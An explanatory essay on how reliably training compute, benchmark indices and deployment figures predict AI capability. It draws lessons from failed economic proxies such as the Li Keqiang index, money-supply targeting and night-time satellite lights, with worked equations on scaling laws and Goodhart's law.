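# Compute, data and deployment trends as proxies for AI capability: how reliable they are and how to test them

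## What AI forecasters want to know and the figures they use instead

AI forecasters want to know what future AI systems will be able to do. They cannot observe this yet, so they use proxies, which are quantities they can measure now. Common proxies are the computation ("compute") used to train a model, the number of chips sold, the volume of training data, and the revenue and user numbers of AI companies. Researchers use such figures to estimate when more powerful systems will arrive, investors use them to decide whether to fund data centres, and the European Union uses training compute to identify models for closer regulation. A proxy is informative only while it rises and falls with capability, which it does not always do.

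A forecaster who wants to know what AI will be able to do in two years can look up how fast training compute has grown. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a projection by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public data on the AI industry, gives a growth rate of 4.6 times a year. At that rate, the largest models in two years will use about 21 times as much compute as the largest models do now. This doesn't establish whether a model with that much compute could keep a company's books. To predict that, the forecaster has to assume something about how extra compute affects what a model can do.

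This assumption is easy to miss in published forecasts. *AI scaling could increase by a factor of 10,000 by 2030*, a news report in The Decoder on an Epoch AI analysis, describes training runs that would exceed GPT-4 in compute by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. A reader who remembers how much more capable GPT-4 was than GPT-2 will expect a similar gain, without noticing that this assumes capability will keep rising with compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more explicit. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing, works out how much money, data and electricity that would take, and states that "continued scaling will lead to continued progress in capabilities."

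The target is what a forecaster wants to know, in this case what AI systems can do. The proxy is the figure used instead, and the link is the relation between the two. Forecasters have different targets. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* begins with whether AI can do a person's whole job, though Epoch AI's polling suggests that people who use AI at work still mostly give it only part of a task. A security agency would care more about whether a model can break into a network. A proxy may have a good link to one of these targets and a poor link to the other.

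### The link as an equation

Forecasters usually write the link as a straight line:

capability = a + b × log(proxy) + error

If the logarithm is base 10, b is the number of capability points associated with each tenfold increase in the proxy. The constant a sets the starting level, and the error term captures how far individual models fall above or below the line. The equation uses a logarithm because work on scaling laws, which relate a model's training compute to its prediction error, has found that steady gains have come from multiplying compute rather than adding fixed amounts.

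To forecast a change, subtract the present from the future. The error term aside, the constant drops out and leaves:

change in capability = b × log(future proxy ÷ present proxy)

A thousandfold increase in compute is three powers of ten, so it should bring 3b points. An increase of 21 times is 1.33 powers of ten and should bring 1.33b. For the forecast to come true, the proxy must grow as projected, and b must stay what it was in the past data. (The constant must also stay constant. Forecasters who fit one line through models from successive years let b absorb whatever has shifted a.)

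The forecast is more sensitive to an error in b than to an equal proportional error in compute. Suppose b is 10 points, so that the two-year forecast is a gain of about 13. If compute reaches only half the projected level, the gain shrinks by 3 points, because it depends on the logarithm of compute and a factor of two is just 0.3 of a power of ten. If b falls by half, the gain also halves, shrinking by nearly 7 points. Forecasters also have less evidence about b. Epoch AI builds its projection of training compute from separate estimates of investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of training runs, each with its own history and limits. The only evidence for b is the line through past models.

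### What goes into a model

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, such as a short word or part of a long one. The size of a training dataset and the length of a model's answer are both measured in tokens.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

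Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of data. Post-training follows, and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behavior that earned a reward. Post-training can greatly change what a model does without a new pretraining run, but a count of models may not reflect that change. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training its earlier model V3, and Epoch AI's projection counts them as one model.

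Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when it runs. It rises with the number of users and the length of the answers. Reasoning models use a lot of it because they write out long intermediate work before they reply. Training compute figures don't include it, although it can affect how well the same model does on a hard problem.

### How researchers score what comes out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Once the best models score near the maximum, forecasters can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart. Epoch AI finds that this saturation tends to come within one to three years.

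Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round that problem. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number per model, on a scale that outlasts any one test. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different exams, and Epoch AI uses them to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying framework, which uses no information about time or compute. If compute had gone into the score, a link between ECI and compute would be circular.

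According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score to date has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If compute grew 4.6-fold a year (0.66 powers of ten) in both cases, b is about 21 points per tenfold increase in compute for the first trend and about 9 for the second. Neither figure isolates the effect of compute, because both include the gains from every other improvement in those years. A forecaster who extrapolated from the models without reasoning would have expected less than half the progress that reasoning models made.

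METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a different scale. According to The Indian Express, METR paid expert software developers to do a set of programming tasks and recorded how long they took. It then gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are systems that work through a task on their own. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A two-hour horizon means tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model spends on them. The horizon doubled about every seven months over the years METR first charted, and more recently every three to four months.

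### From a score to an ability

ECI and the time horizon are themselves indirect measures of what forecasters want to know. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) distinguishes two inferences that a user of such scores has to make. The first is from the measurement to the thing measured, for instance from a mark on a maths test to skill at answering questions of that sort. The second is from that skill to what the user cares about, such as being good at mathematics. For an AI model, the user might first infer skill at self-contained coding tasks from a coding score, then infer from that skill how well the model can do a software engineer's work.

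Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that the organisation does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard expected of employees. The leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Three weeks later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the employee standard. The tasks come from one small employer, so the percentages may not apply to other workplaces. Hong and colleagues give more general reasons for the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work: benchmark designers often choose tasks that separate new models from old ones rather than from people, they favour tasks that are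 easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the test.

Such gaps weaken some claims more than others. Suppose the score rises with the ability that matters, but nobody knows the exact relationship between them. If model A outscores model B, then A is still the more able model, apart from noise. But if A scores twice as high as B, A could be slightly more able or vastly more able. Lewis gives the example of a maths test on which one person gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4. Nobody would conclude that the first person is 50% better at maths.

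Calling one model "twice as capable" as another also requires a scale with a true zero, as "twice as hot" does, and ECI has none. Lewis points out that Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150, because it had changed the scale, not because the model had changed. Projecting a trend doesn't require a true zero, but it requires more than a ranking, because equal steps on the scale have to mean equal gains in ability. Otherwise b will seem to change when only the spacing of the scale has changed. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, objects to much trend-reading for this reason, because people look for accelerations in scores that have no natural units.

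A forecast from the bank Morgan Stanley shows how easily forecasters overlook this distinction in practice. *Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the bank's analysts expected a leap in the first half of 2026 because American laboratories had accumulated so much compute, and that they cited Musk's belief that ten times the compute doubles a model's "intelligence". Taken literally, this rule makes intelligence proportional to compute raised to the power 0.3, so a thousandfold increase in compute would multiply intelligence by eight. Testing the rule would require a scale of intelligence with a true zero, and without one its precise-looking slope describes a quantity that nobody has measured.

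### Why forecasters use proxies anyway

Forecasters use training compute as a proxy for capability partly because the record is long. Epoch AI can use its compute data to compare models from 2010 onwards, a period in which several generations of benchmarks have been introduced and replaced.

Forecasters can also observe inputs before the models they will be used to train exist to be benchmarked. A data centre takes years to plan and build, and its size indicates how much training it could support. In December 2025, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale training runs each month, and expected the company's Wisconsin site to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

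Inputs also run into physical limits that engineers can estimate. The analysis that The Decoder reported estimated that training runs of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with power supply and chip production as the main obstacles. Epoch AI also argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, and expects the largest models to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so the trend could slow unless developers add chips faster. Forecasters can include these limits in compute projections, but the limits don't cap capability in the same way, because better methods can raise it without more compute.

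### Ranking, projecting and setting thresholds

How reliable a proxy must be depends on what it is used for. To rank existing models by compute, a forecaster needs b to be positive and the predicted gap between the models to be large compared with the error term. If one model used twice the compute of another, they are only 0.3b points apart on the line, and ordinary scatter can easily reverse their order. Even with a direct capability score, the ranking can depend on which capability is measured. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall ECI but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version.

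Projection requires more, because the size of b matters as well as its sign, and b has to hold for models that do not exist yet. Extrapolating the capability score directly, instead of using an input as a proxy, does not remove this difficulty. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI score of 174 in autumn 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this score as higher than the trend among reasoning models before Astra would have predicted. It may be scatter or the start of a steeper trend, and one model is not enough to tell which.

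Regulators can also use compute to decide which models to scrutinise. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Such a threshold can be useful even if models just above it are not much more capable than those just below, as long as few dangerous models fall below it and inspectors can handle the number above it. Both conditions can fail over time. If developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute, models that the threshold would once have caught will fall below it. The number of models above any fixed threshold also grows. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models over 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Only one model was above 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, but by 2030 a threshold set there would cover a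 large part of the industry, and regulators would have to examine all of those models or move the threshold.

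## How measures of economic growth stopped tracking growth

Economists have used proxies for much longer than AI forecasters have, and several of those proxies have failed. They usually want to estimate growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Statistical offices publish GDP late and revise it often, and officials in some countries have reasons to distort it, so economists look for quantities that are quicker to count or harder to fake. Three cases have a long enough record to show how a proxy's relationship to GDP growth changes: electricity, rail freight and bank lending in China; the money supply in Britain and the United States; and the light that satellites record at night.

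### The Li Keqiang index

In March 2007 Li Keqiang, then Communist Party secretary of the north-eastern province of Liaoning, had dinner with the American ambassador. According to the embassy's cable, which Scoop's *Cablegate* reproduces, Li called GDP figures "man-made" and preferred to watch Liaoning's electricity consumption, rail cargo and the loans its banks paid out. He thought the rail and loan figures were fairly accurate because railways charge by weight and banks charge interest.

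WikiLeaks made the cable public in 2010, and The Economist turned the three figures into an index that December. The Economist's *Qiang Ker-ching* (2023) says the magazine did this partly for fun. The index then got its own Bloomberg ticker and inspired a similar one for India. Li had been talking about one industrial province, but the index covered all of China. The cable also gives no formula for combining the figures, so users had to choose weights. Most took a simple average of the three growth rates.

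People had some reason to distrust China's official GDP figures. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2017) cites an estimate that China may have grown by 2% a year or less between 1997 and 2001, against an official 7.1%. It also notes that provincial GDP figures add up to about 5.6% more than the national total, and that forecasters suspect provincial governors of exaggerating. Electricity use appeared to be a good substitute. *克強指数は GDP統計よりも中国経済の実態を正確に反映するか（1）* (Taniguchi, 2015), a Japanese paper on whether the Keqiang index reflects China's economy better than GDP statistics do, shows that real GDP grew 1.70-fold from 2005 to 2010 and electricity use 1.68-fold.

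China's GDP and electricity use diverged in 2014, when GDP grew by 7.4% and electricity use by 3.8%. *Economic Rebalancing and Electricity Demand in China* (He, Lin and Yuan, 2015) calculates that each 1% of GDP growth that year came with only 0.51% more electricity use, the lowest ratio since 1998. In 2015 electricity growth dropped below 1%, while official GDP growth stayed just under 7%. *What to Trust?*, by the fund manager Matthews Asia, reports that rail freight shrank by 12%. Many analysts concluded that the government was hiding a slump. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics reports that their estimates of "true" growth were often below 5% and sometimes below 3%.

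### How honest figures can diverge

Taniguchi points out that in 2012 industry used 72.8% of China's electricity but produced only 38.4% of its GDP. Suppose industry then grows by 2% in a year and the rest of the economy by 9%, and that neither changes how much electricity it uses per unit of output. The two growth rates are:

GDP growth = 0.384 × 2% + 0.616 × 9% ≈ 6.3%

electricity growth = 0.728 × 2% + 0.272 × 9% ≈ 3.9%

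An analyst who was used to the two growing together would read 3.9% as the true rate of GDP growth and accuse the statistical office of adding more than two points. Yet every figure in the example is correct. The size of the error follows from a simple formula:

electricity growth − GDP growth = (industry's share of electricity − industry's share of GDP) × (industry's growth − growth of the rest)

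The first bracket is 0.344 and the second is −7 points, which gives a gap of −2.4 points. Conversely, electricity use overstates growth when industry grows faster than the rest of the economy. Taniguchi finds that electricity use grew faster than GDP in every year from 2000 to 2007, so when Li made his remark, his favourite indicator implied that official figures understated growth. Across 30 provinces, the correlation between growth in electricity use and growth in GDP was only 0.15. From 2004 to 2013, electricity use grew 5.78-fold in Xinjiang while GDP grew 2.55-fold, and in Heilongjiang electricity use grew 1.61-fold while GDP grew 2.62-fold.

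The example shows that the figures can diverge without anyone lying, but it explains little of the gap in 2015. Matthews Asia puts industrial growth that year at 6%. For GDP to have grown by 6.9%, the rest of the economy must have grown by about 7.5%. With the 2012 shares, the formula then gives a gap of only half a point, while the actual gap was about six points. Changes within industry may account for some of the difference, since steel production fell by 2%. But *Regional electricity demand and economic transition in China* (Lin, Liu and He, 2020) reports that the six most energy-intensive industries grew by 6.3%, about as fast as industry as a whole. The remaining explanations are that the economy used less electricity per unit of output or that output was overstated, and the electricity figures can't distinguish between them.

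The change was not permanent either. In 2015, He and colleagues suggested that China was entering a phase in which electricity demand would grow slowly relative to GDP. But Lin and colleagues report that electricity use grew by 5% to 8% a year from 2016 to 2018, although GDP growth stayed below 7% and services continued to grow as a share of the economy. He and colleagues had also fitted three curves to the same provincial data, and in all three, a larger service sector meant lower electricity use at a given income. Their projections for 2030 ranged from 5,308 kilowatt-hours per person, on a curve that flattens out, to 8,292 on a straight line. By 2018 consumption was already about 4,900 per person, the level that the flattening curve gave for 2020.

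Rail freight also became harder to interpret because goods were moving to the roads. Matthews Asia reports that rail's share of Chinese freight fell from 14% in 2006 to 7% in 2015, while the share carried on highways rose from 72% to 79%. A fall in rail tonnage could therefore mean less trade or a shift to road transport. According to the same commentary, over half of rail freight is coal, much of which goes to power stations, so an index that includes both rail and electricity partly counts the same activity twice.

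### Checking the indicators against an outside measure

Economists needed other evidence to tell whether the indicators or the GDP figures were at fault. In *On the Reliability of Chinese Output Figures*, Fernald, Malkin and Spiegel (2013) first checked whether the relation between the two had changed. They combined Li's three indicators into one index, estimated its relation to GDP on data from 2000 to the third quarter of 2009, and used that relation to predict GDP up to the end of 2012. The predictions were close to the official figures, so the relation still held in 2012. The researchers note that this test can't detect a constant bias. If officials had overstated growth by the same amount every year, the estimated relation would already include the overstatement.

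A later San Francisco Fed study, *Is China Fudging its Figures?* (Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel, 2015), used a benchmark that Chinese officials do not control, namely exports to China and Hong Kong as recorded by the United States, the euro area and Japan. If Chinese activity slows, the country should import less. The study compared these trade figures with all 1,023 possible combinations of ten indicators. Statistical tests placed a structural break, a lasting change in the link, around the turn of 2008, so the study concentrated on 2008 to 2014.

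In those years rail freight alone explained 75% of the variation in imports, more than GDP or any other single indicator. Electricity did about as well as GDP. Bank lending had no statistically significant relation to imports, which is why Li's full set of indicators did only slightly better than GDP. The best combination replaced lending with retail sales and the use of raw materials, and explained 88% of the variation.

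Clark and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about lending. They judged the indicators against satellite records of night-time light. Errors in those records come from weather and ageing sensors, so they have little to do with the errors of officials who compile loan or freight statistics. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, an indicator that moves with the lights must do so because both reflect real economic activity. They estimated how light growth in 27 provincial groupings from 2004 to 2013 depended on all three indicators together. The coefficients were 0.153 for electricity, 0.035 for rail freight and 0.275 for bank loans. Dividing each by their sum gives best weights of 33%, 8% and 59%.

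The new weights changed the reading of the 2015 scare. Loans had kept growing while rail freight collapsed, so with equal weights the index implied GDP growth of 6.3% in the last quarter of 2015, and with the new ones 8.2%, with a 95% interval from 7.1% to 9.2%. The official figure, on the same basis, was 6.6%. (To turn their index into a growth rate, the authors matched it to official GDP before 2013, so a constant exaggeration would escape them too.)

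The two teams disagree largely because they used different benchmarks. Imports from the three trading partners are goods, many of them inputs to manufacturing, so a benchmark based on them will favour freight and electricity over anything that tracks services. Lights could favour loans for a similar reason, if banks lend heavily for construction and if building sites and new buildings are bright. Clark and colleagues tried to allow for this by adding each province's farm, industrial and service output to the calculation, and the coefficient on loans did not change. Both studies found that some of Li's three indicators are more informative than others. The trade data in the other study end in 2014, so only Clark and colleagues tested whether growth collapsed in 2015. Their results don't support a collapse.

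The Economist argues that the covid-19 pandemic, rather than falling electricity use per unit of GDP, ruined the index, because retail sales, air travel and property fell much further than industry, electricity or rail freight. If electricity use falls behind GDP at a steady rate, analysts can adjust for the trend and still learn from departures from it. The New York Fed team had by then also proposed replacing bank loans with M2, a measure of the money supply, because loan figures missed a crackdown on lending outside the banks. But M2 then grew quickly at the end of 2022 because people were hoarding cash.

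### Money as a guide to national income

Western central banks had already learned that a rising money supply need not mean rising activity. The usual starting point is an identity:

money × velocity = nominal income

Nominal income is GDP in current prices, and velocity is the number of times a year that the average pound or dollar is spent on the goods and services in GDP. The equation is true by definition, because economists calculate velocity by dividing nominal income by the money stock. It can be used to forecast income only if velocity is predictable. Income growth is roughly money growth plus velocity growth, so misjudging velocity growth by five percentage points makes the forecast of income growth wrong by about five points.

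Margaret Thatcher's government built its economic strategy on this rule. In March 1980 it announced falling targets for the growth of sterling M3 (notes and coin plus British residents' sterling deposits in British banks). The targets were 7% to 11% in the first year and 6% to 10% in the second, but sterling M3 grew by close to 20% and then by about 13%. Output nevertheless fell in 1980 and 1981, and inflation dropped from a peak of nearly 22% in May 1980 to below 5% in 1983. If velocity had been stable, such rapid money growth would have led to an inflationary boom.

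Banks and their customers had changed how they used deposits. For much of the 1970s the Bank of England penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, under a scheme that bankers called the corset. Banks responded by arranging loans through bills that they guaranteed but other investors held, so the lending never appeared in their deposits or in sterling M3. After the government abolished the corset in June 1980, banks brought this business back onto their books, and sterling M3 jumped by about 8% in two months without a matching change in spending. High interest rates also encouraged people to hold deposits as savings. Velocity fell, and forecasts based on the old velocity overstated inflation and spending. The government raised its target ranges in 1982 and stopped targeting sterling M3 in 1987.

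In the United States, velocity moved the other way. The Federal Reserve had relied on M2 through much of the 1980s because M2 velocity kept returning to the same long-run average. M2 includes cash, bank accounts, small fixed-term deposits and household money market funds. It grew by only about 2% in 1992 and 1.5% in 1993, which suggested that nominal income would barely grow, but nominal GDP grew by about 6% and 5% in those years.

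Short-term interest rates had fallen a long way, and savers were moving money from fixed-term deposits into bond and share funds, which M2 leaves out. The government was also closing hundreds of failed savings banks, and their depositors often moved their money when that happened. In July 1993 the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that the Fed no longer treated M2 as a reliable indicator. M2's velocity rose by nearly a fifth between 1990 and 1997. Some Fed economists tried to repair the measure by adding bond funds, which accounted for part of the missing money.

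### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, explained one reason for such failures in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975). The Bank had estimated how the demand for money depended on income and interest rates, and hoped to use interest rates to control money growth. In 1971 it removed limits on bank lending and let banks compete for deposits. Sterling M3 then grew by about a quarter a year in 1972 and 1973, much faster than the estimates implied. Goodhart remarked, half in jest, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure".

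The corset is a clear case of a proxy failing because people acted on it. As long as nobody cared about the volume of deposits, economists could infer something from it about the volume of credit. Once the Bank penalised deposit growth, banks had a reason to supply the same credit in a form that the Bank did not count, so deposits fell relative to credit.

Robert Lucas, an economist at the University of Chicago, made a different argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) about models that economists fitted to past data and then used to predict the effect of a new policy. People's behaviour depends on what they expect the government to do, so the fitted slopes partly reflect the old policy and can change when the policy does, even if nobody tries to manipulate a statistic.

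A small model shows why. Suppose output rises above its normal level only when money grows faster than people expected, because firms mistake the extra spending for real demand:

output = θ × (money growth − expected money growth) + noise

Suppose also that the central bank lets a share ρ of each year's departure from average money growth carry over into the next, and then adds a new shock that nobody can foresee. In departures from the average:

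money growth = ρ × last year's money growth + shock

People know the rule, so they expect ρ times last year's money growth, and only the shock affects output. An economist who ignores expectations and plots output against money growth finds a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of money growth. If the shocks have variance σ², the covariance is θσ² and the variance of money growth is σ² ÷ (1 − ρ²). The fitted slope is therefore:

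b = θ × (1 − ρ²)

If ρ is 0.5, the slope b is 0.75θ. If the bank changes its policy so that ρ becomes 0.9, people foresee more of each year's money growth and b drops to 0.19θ, even though firms respond to surprises as they did before because θ has not changed. An economist who used the old slope to predict the effects of the new policy would expect a response about four times too large.

Goodhart's law applies when someone has a reason to act on the proxy, whereas Lucas's argument requires only a change of policy that people take into account. A regulator can respond to Goodhart's law by looking for a quantity that is harder to manipulate. Lucas wanted economists to estimate the parts of behaviour that stay the same when policy changes, such as θ here. His critique matters less in practice when people don't follow policy closely. If few of them notice that ρ has changed, the old slope will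 still predict well for a while.

### Night-time lights

Satellites offer a proxy that no finance ministry compiles. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, reasoned that people use more light in the evening as they produce and consume more. Over 188 countries from 1992 to 2008, they found that 1% more light went with about 0.3% more GDP. They did not propose to discard official statistics, but to combine the two:

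estimated growth = λ × official growth + (1 − λ) × growth predicted from lights

The weight λ depends on the quality of the official statistics. For countries with poor statistics, λ was about one half, and the combined estimates differed from official growth rates by up to three percentage points a year.

The records come from a series of American military weather satellites. Processing removes cloud and passing lights such as forest fires, then gives each square kilometre a brightness value from 0 to 63. Economists add up these values over a province or country. No satellite lasted for the whole period, and Clark and colleagues show that China's measured light jumped when a considerably more sensitive one took over in 2010. Ageing sensors caused other swings. From 2005 to 2013, growth in national light was uncorrelated with growth in official GDP.

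The same data still showed a clear relation between provinces. When one province's nominal GDP grew one percentage point faster than another's, its light grew 0.54 points faster. If a new sensor makes every place appear 20% brighter, national light seems to grow by 20% that year, but the increase is the same in every province and cancels out when provinces are compared within that year. Clark and colleagues make this correction by estimating a separate shift for each year, which also removes any real change that affects the whole country, such as a nationwide switch to cheaper or brighter lamps.

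The correction works less well for places near the top of the brightness scale, which ends at 63. When the sensor changes, a rural square kilometre with a value of 20 can rise to 24, but a city centre already at 63 cannot rise. Provinces with large bright cities would then appear to grow more slowly than rural ones purely because of the equipment. Clark and colleagues therefore also let each year's shift depend on how urban a province was in 2004, and got similar results. Once national shifts are removed, the lights can no longer measure national growth by themselves, which is one reason Clark and colleagues used them to judge other indicators. A newer satellite sensor has recorded lights since 2012, but its record is shorter, and joining the two series requires estimating how the old readings correspond to the new.

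### Five ways a link can fail

These cases suggest five ways the link between a proxy and its target can fail. This is a working list, not a standard classification, and a link can fail in more than one way at once.

| How the link fails | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Composition shift | The mix of activities behind the proxy changes | Services grow faster than industry, so China's GDP outgrows its electricity use |
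| Efficiency change | Each unit of the proxy yields more or less of the target | China used 19% less energy per unit of GDP in 2010 than in 2005 |
| Omitted input | Something the proxy does not count begins to drive the target | Lorries take over freight from Chinese railways; American savers move money into funds outside M2 |
| Targeting | People act on the proxy itself | British banks move lending into bills to escape the corset |
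| Instrument change | The way of measuring the proxy or the target changes | A more sensitive satellite starts recording China's lights in 2010 |

These kinds of failure can overlap. The fall in energy use per unit of GDP that Taniguchi reports probably combines better equipment with a move towards less energy-intensive work, and electricity use per unit of GDP fell by only about 1% over the same five years. Lucas's example is closest to an omitted input, since expectations affect output but a measure of money doesn't include them. A proxy can also appear to fail because of problems in the data it is compared with. Fernald and Spiegel, in *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?*, found that official Chinese growth was unusually smooth from 2013 while imports and other indicators kept fluctuating, so part of any divergence after that date may come from the GDP figures.

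The right repair depends on which of these has happened. If the mix of activities has shifted, analysts can often re-weight the index or add a component that covers the growing sector, as the San Francisco Fed did with retail sales. In *Verifying China’s COVID-19 Recovery Using the FRBSF China CAT*, Beauregard, Fernald and Spiegel (2020) report that the Fed's broader index of Chinese activity fell 6.4 standard deviations below trend in early 2020 and had almost returned to trend by the third quarter, in line with official GDP. Re-weighting helps less when people target the indicators, because they can start targeting whichever one gains weight.

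Repaired weights can also go out of date. The four indicators that Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel found best for the years after 2008 explained 88% of the variation in China's imports in that period. For the years before 2008, the same four explained 13% and ranked 612th out of 1,023 combinations of indicators.

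## How training compute is turned into a capability forecast

Forecasts from training compute rely on a series of estimates, each of which can go out of date. A forecaster projects how much compute developers will use, estimates how well a model trained with that much compute will predict text, converts this into a capability score, and works out when the score will reach a chosen level. Many forecasters now skip the text-prediction step and fit capability to compute directly. Either way, they have to decide how much of past progress came from extra compute and how much from better methods. This decision hardly affects the forecast while compute keeps growing at its old rate, but it affects the forecast a great deal if compute growth slows.

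### From compute to prediction error

The training compute of a language model depends on its number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, and on the number of tokens it trains on. Each token costs about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute C is therefore:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

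Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a formula to the results. It is usually called the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team trained to test its conclusions:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the error added by having limited parameters and limited data.

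In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI re-estimated the coefficients of the Chinchilla scaling formula using data they recovered from a figure in the original paper. The published formula fitted these data poorly, and its confidence intervals were so narrow that the original team would have needed over 600,000 training runs to justify them.

| Estimate | E | A | α | B | β |
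|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

To find the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, suppose that the developer always chooses the N and D that give the lowest loss for the compute available. Substituting D = C/6N into the formula and minimising over N shows that both penalties then shrink in the same proportion:

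L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The exponent is −0.154 with the original coefficients and −0.178 with the new ones, so ten times the compute cuts the part of the loss above E by 30% or 34%. Total loss falls by a much smaller percentage. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP lowers it from 1.91 to 1.85 with the original coefficients, and from 1.96 to 1.91 with the new ones. The next tenfold increase lowers it by about two-thirds as much.

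The two versions forecast similar losses but imply different optimal model sizes and amounts of training data. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the original coefficients give 41 billion parameters and nearly 100 tokens per parameter. The new ones give 96 billion parameters and about 18 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

These formulas are the historical basis of compute forecasting. They cover only pretraining, with 2022 model designs and data, and assume that developers can find as many tokens as the optimum requires. The exponent also depends on how developers train their models. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses −0.155 in its main calculation, but also uses −0.057, from a scaling law that predates Chinchilla, as an alternative. With −0.057, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by only 12%.

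### From prediction error to a score and a date

A forecaster can't tell from a loss of 1.91 which tasks a model can do, so Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson convert loss into scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, by fitting an S-shaped curve. A small fall in loss raises the score a lot in the middle of the curve and hardly at all near either end. They inferred each model's loss from its size and training data with a Chinchilla formula instead of measuring it, so any error in that formula carries over into the curve. The curve levels off at 80% because no model in their data scored higher.

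Some tasks require several correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes five steps 17% of the time. At 80% per step, it completes them 33% of the time. A ten-point gain on the benchmark thus nearly doubles success on the longer task, although the loss may have changed very little.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, fits capability directly to compute as a + k ln(compute), where a is a constant and k is the slope. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.718) adds k to capability, and multiplying it by 10 adds about 2.3k.

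The last step is to turn a score into a date. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best score rose by about 0.55 a year. At that rate, another gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take 1.9 years. The paper's central estimate of k is 0.168, so compute would have to grow about 520-fold to produce the same gain on its own. If compute grows 4.6-fold a year, that would take 4.1 years. A forecast based only on compute gives a date more than two years later because it leaves out improvements in method.

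### Effective compute

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. This is an efficiency change, one of the ways in which the economic proxies failed, and AI forecasters try to allow for it by building it into the proxy:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic factor

If a new method reaches the old capability with a third of the compute, the algorithmic factor triples. The yearly growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency are also multiplied together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows by a factor of about 5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 2 to 6, for a combined factor of 10 to 30. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a combined factor of about 10 a year, which it describes as conservative.

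Researchers call the growth of the algorithmic factor "algorithmic progress", although much of it may come from better training data. Anson Ho therefore prefers the term "software progress" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

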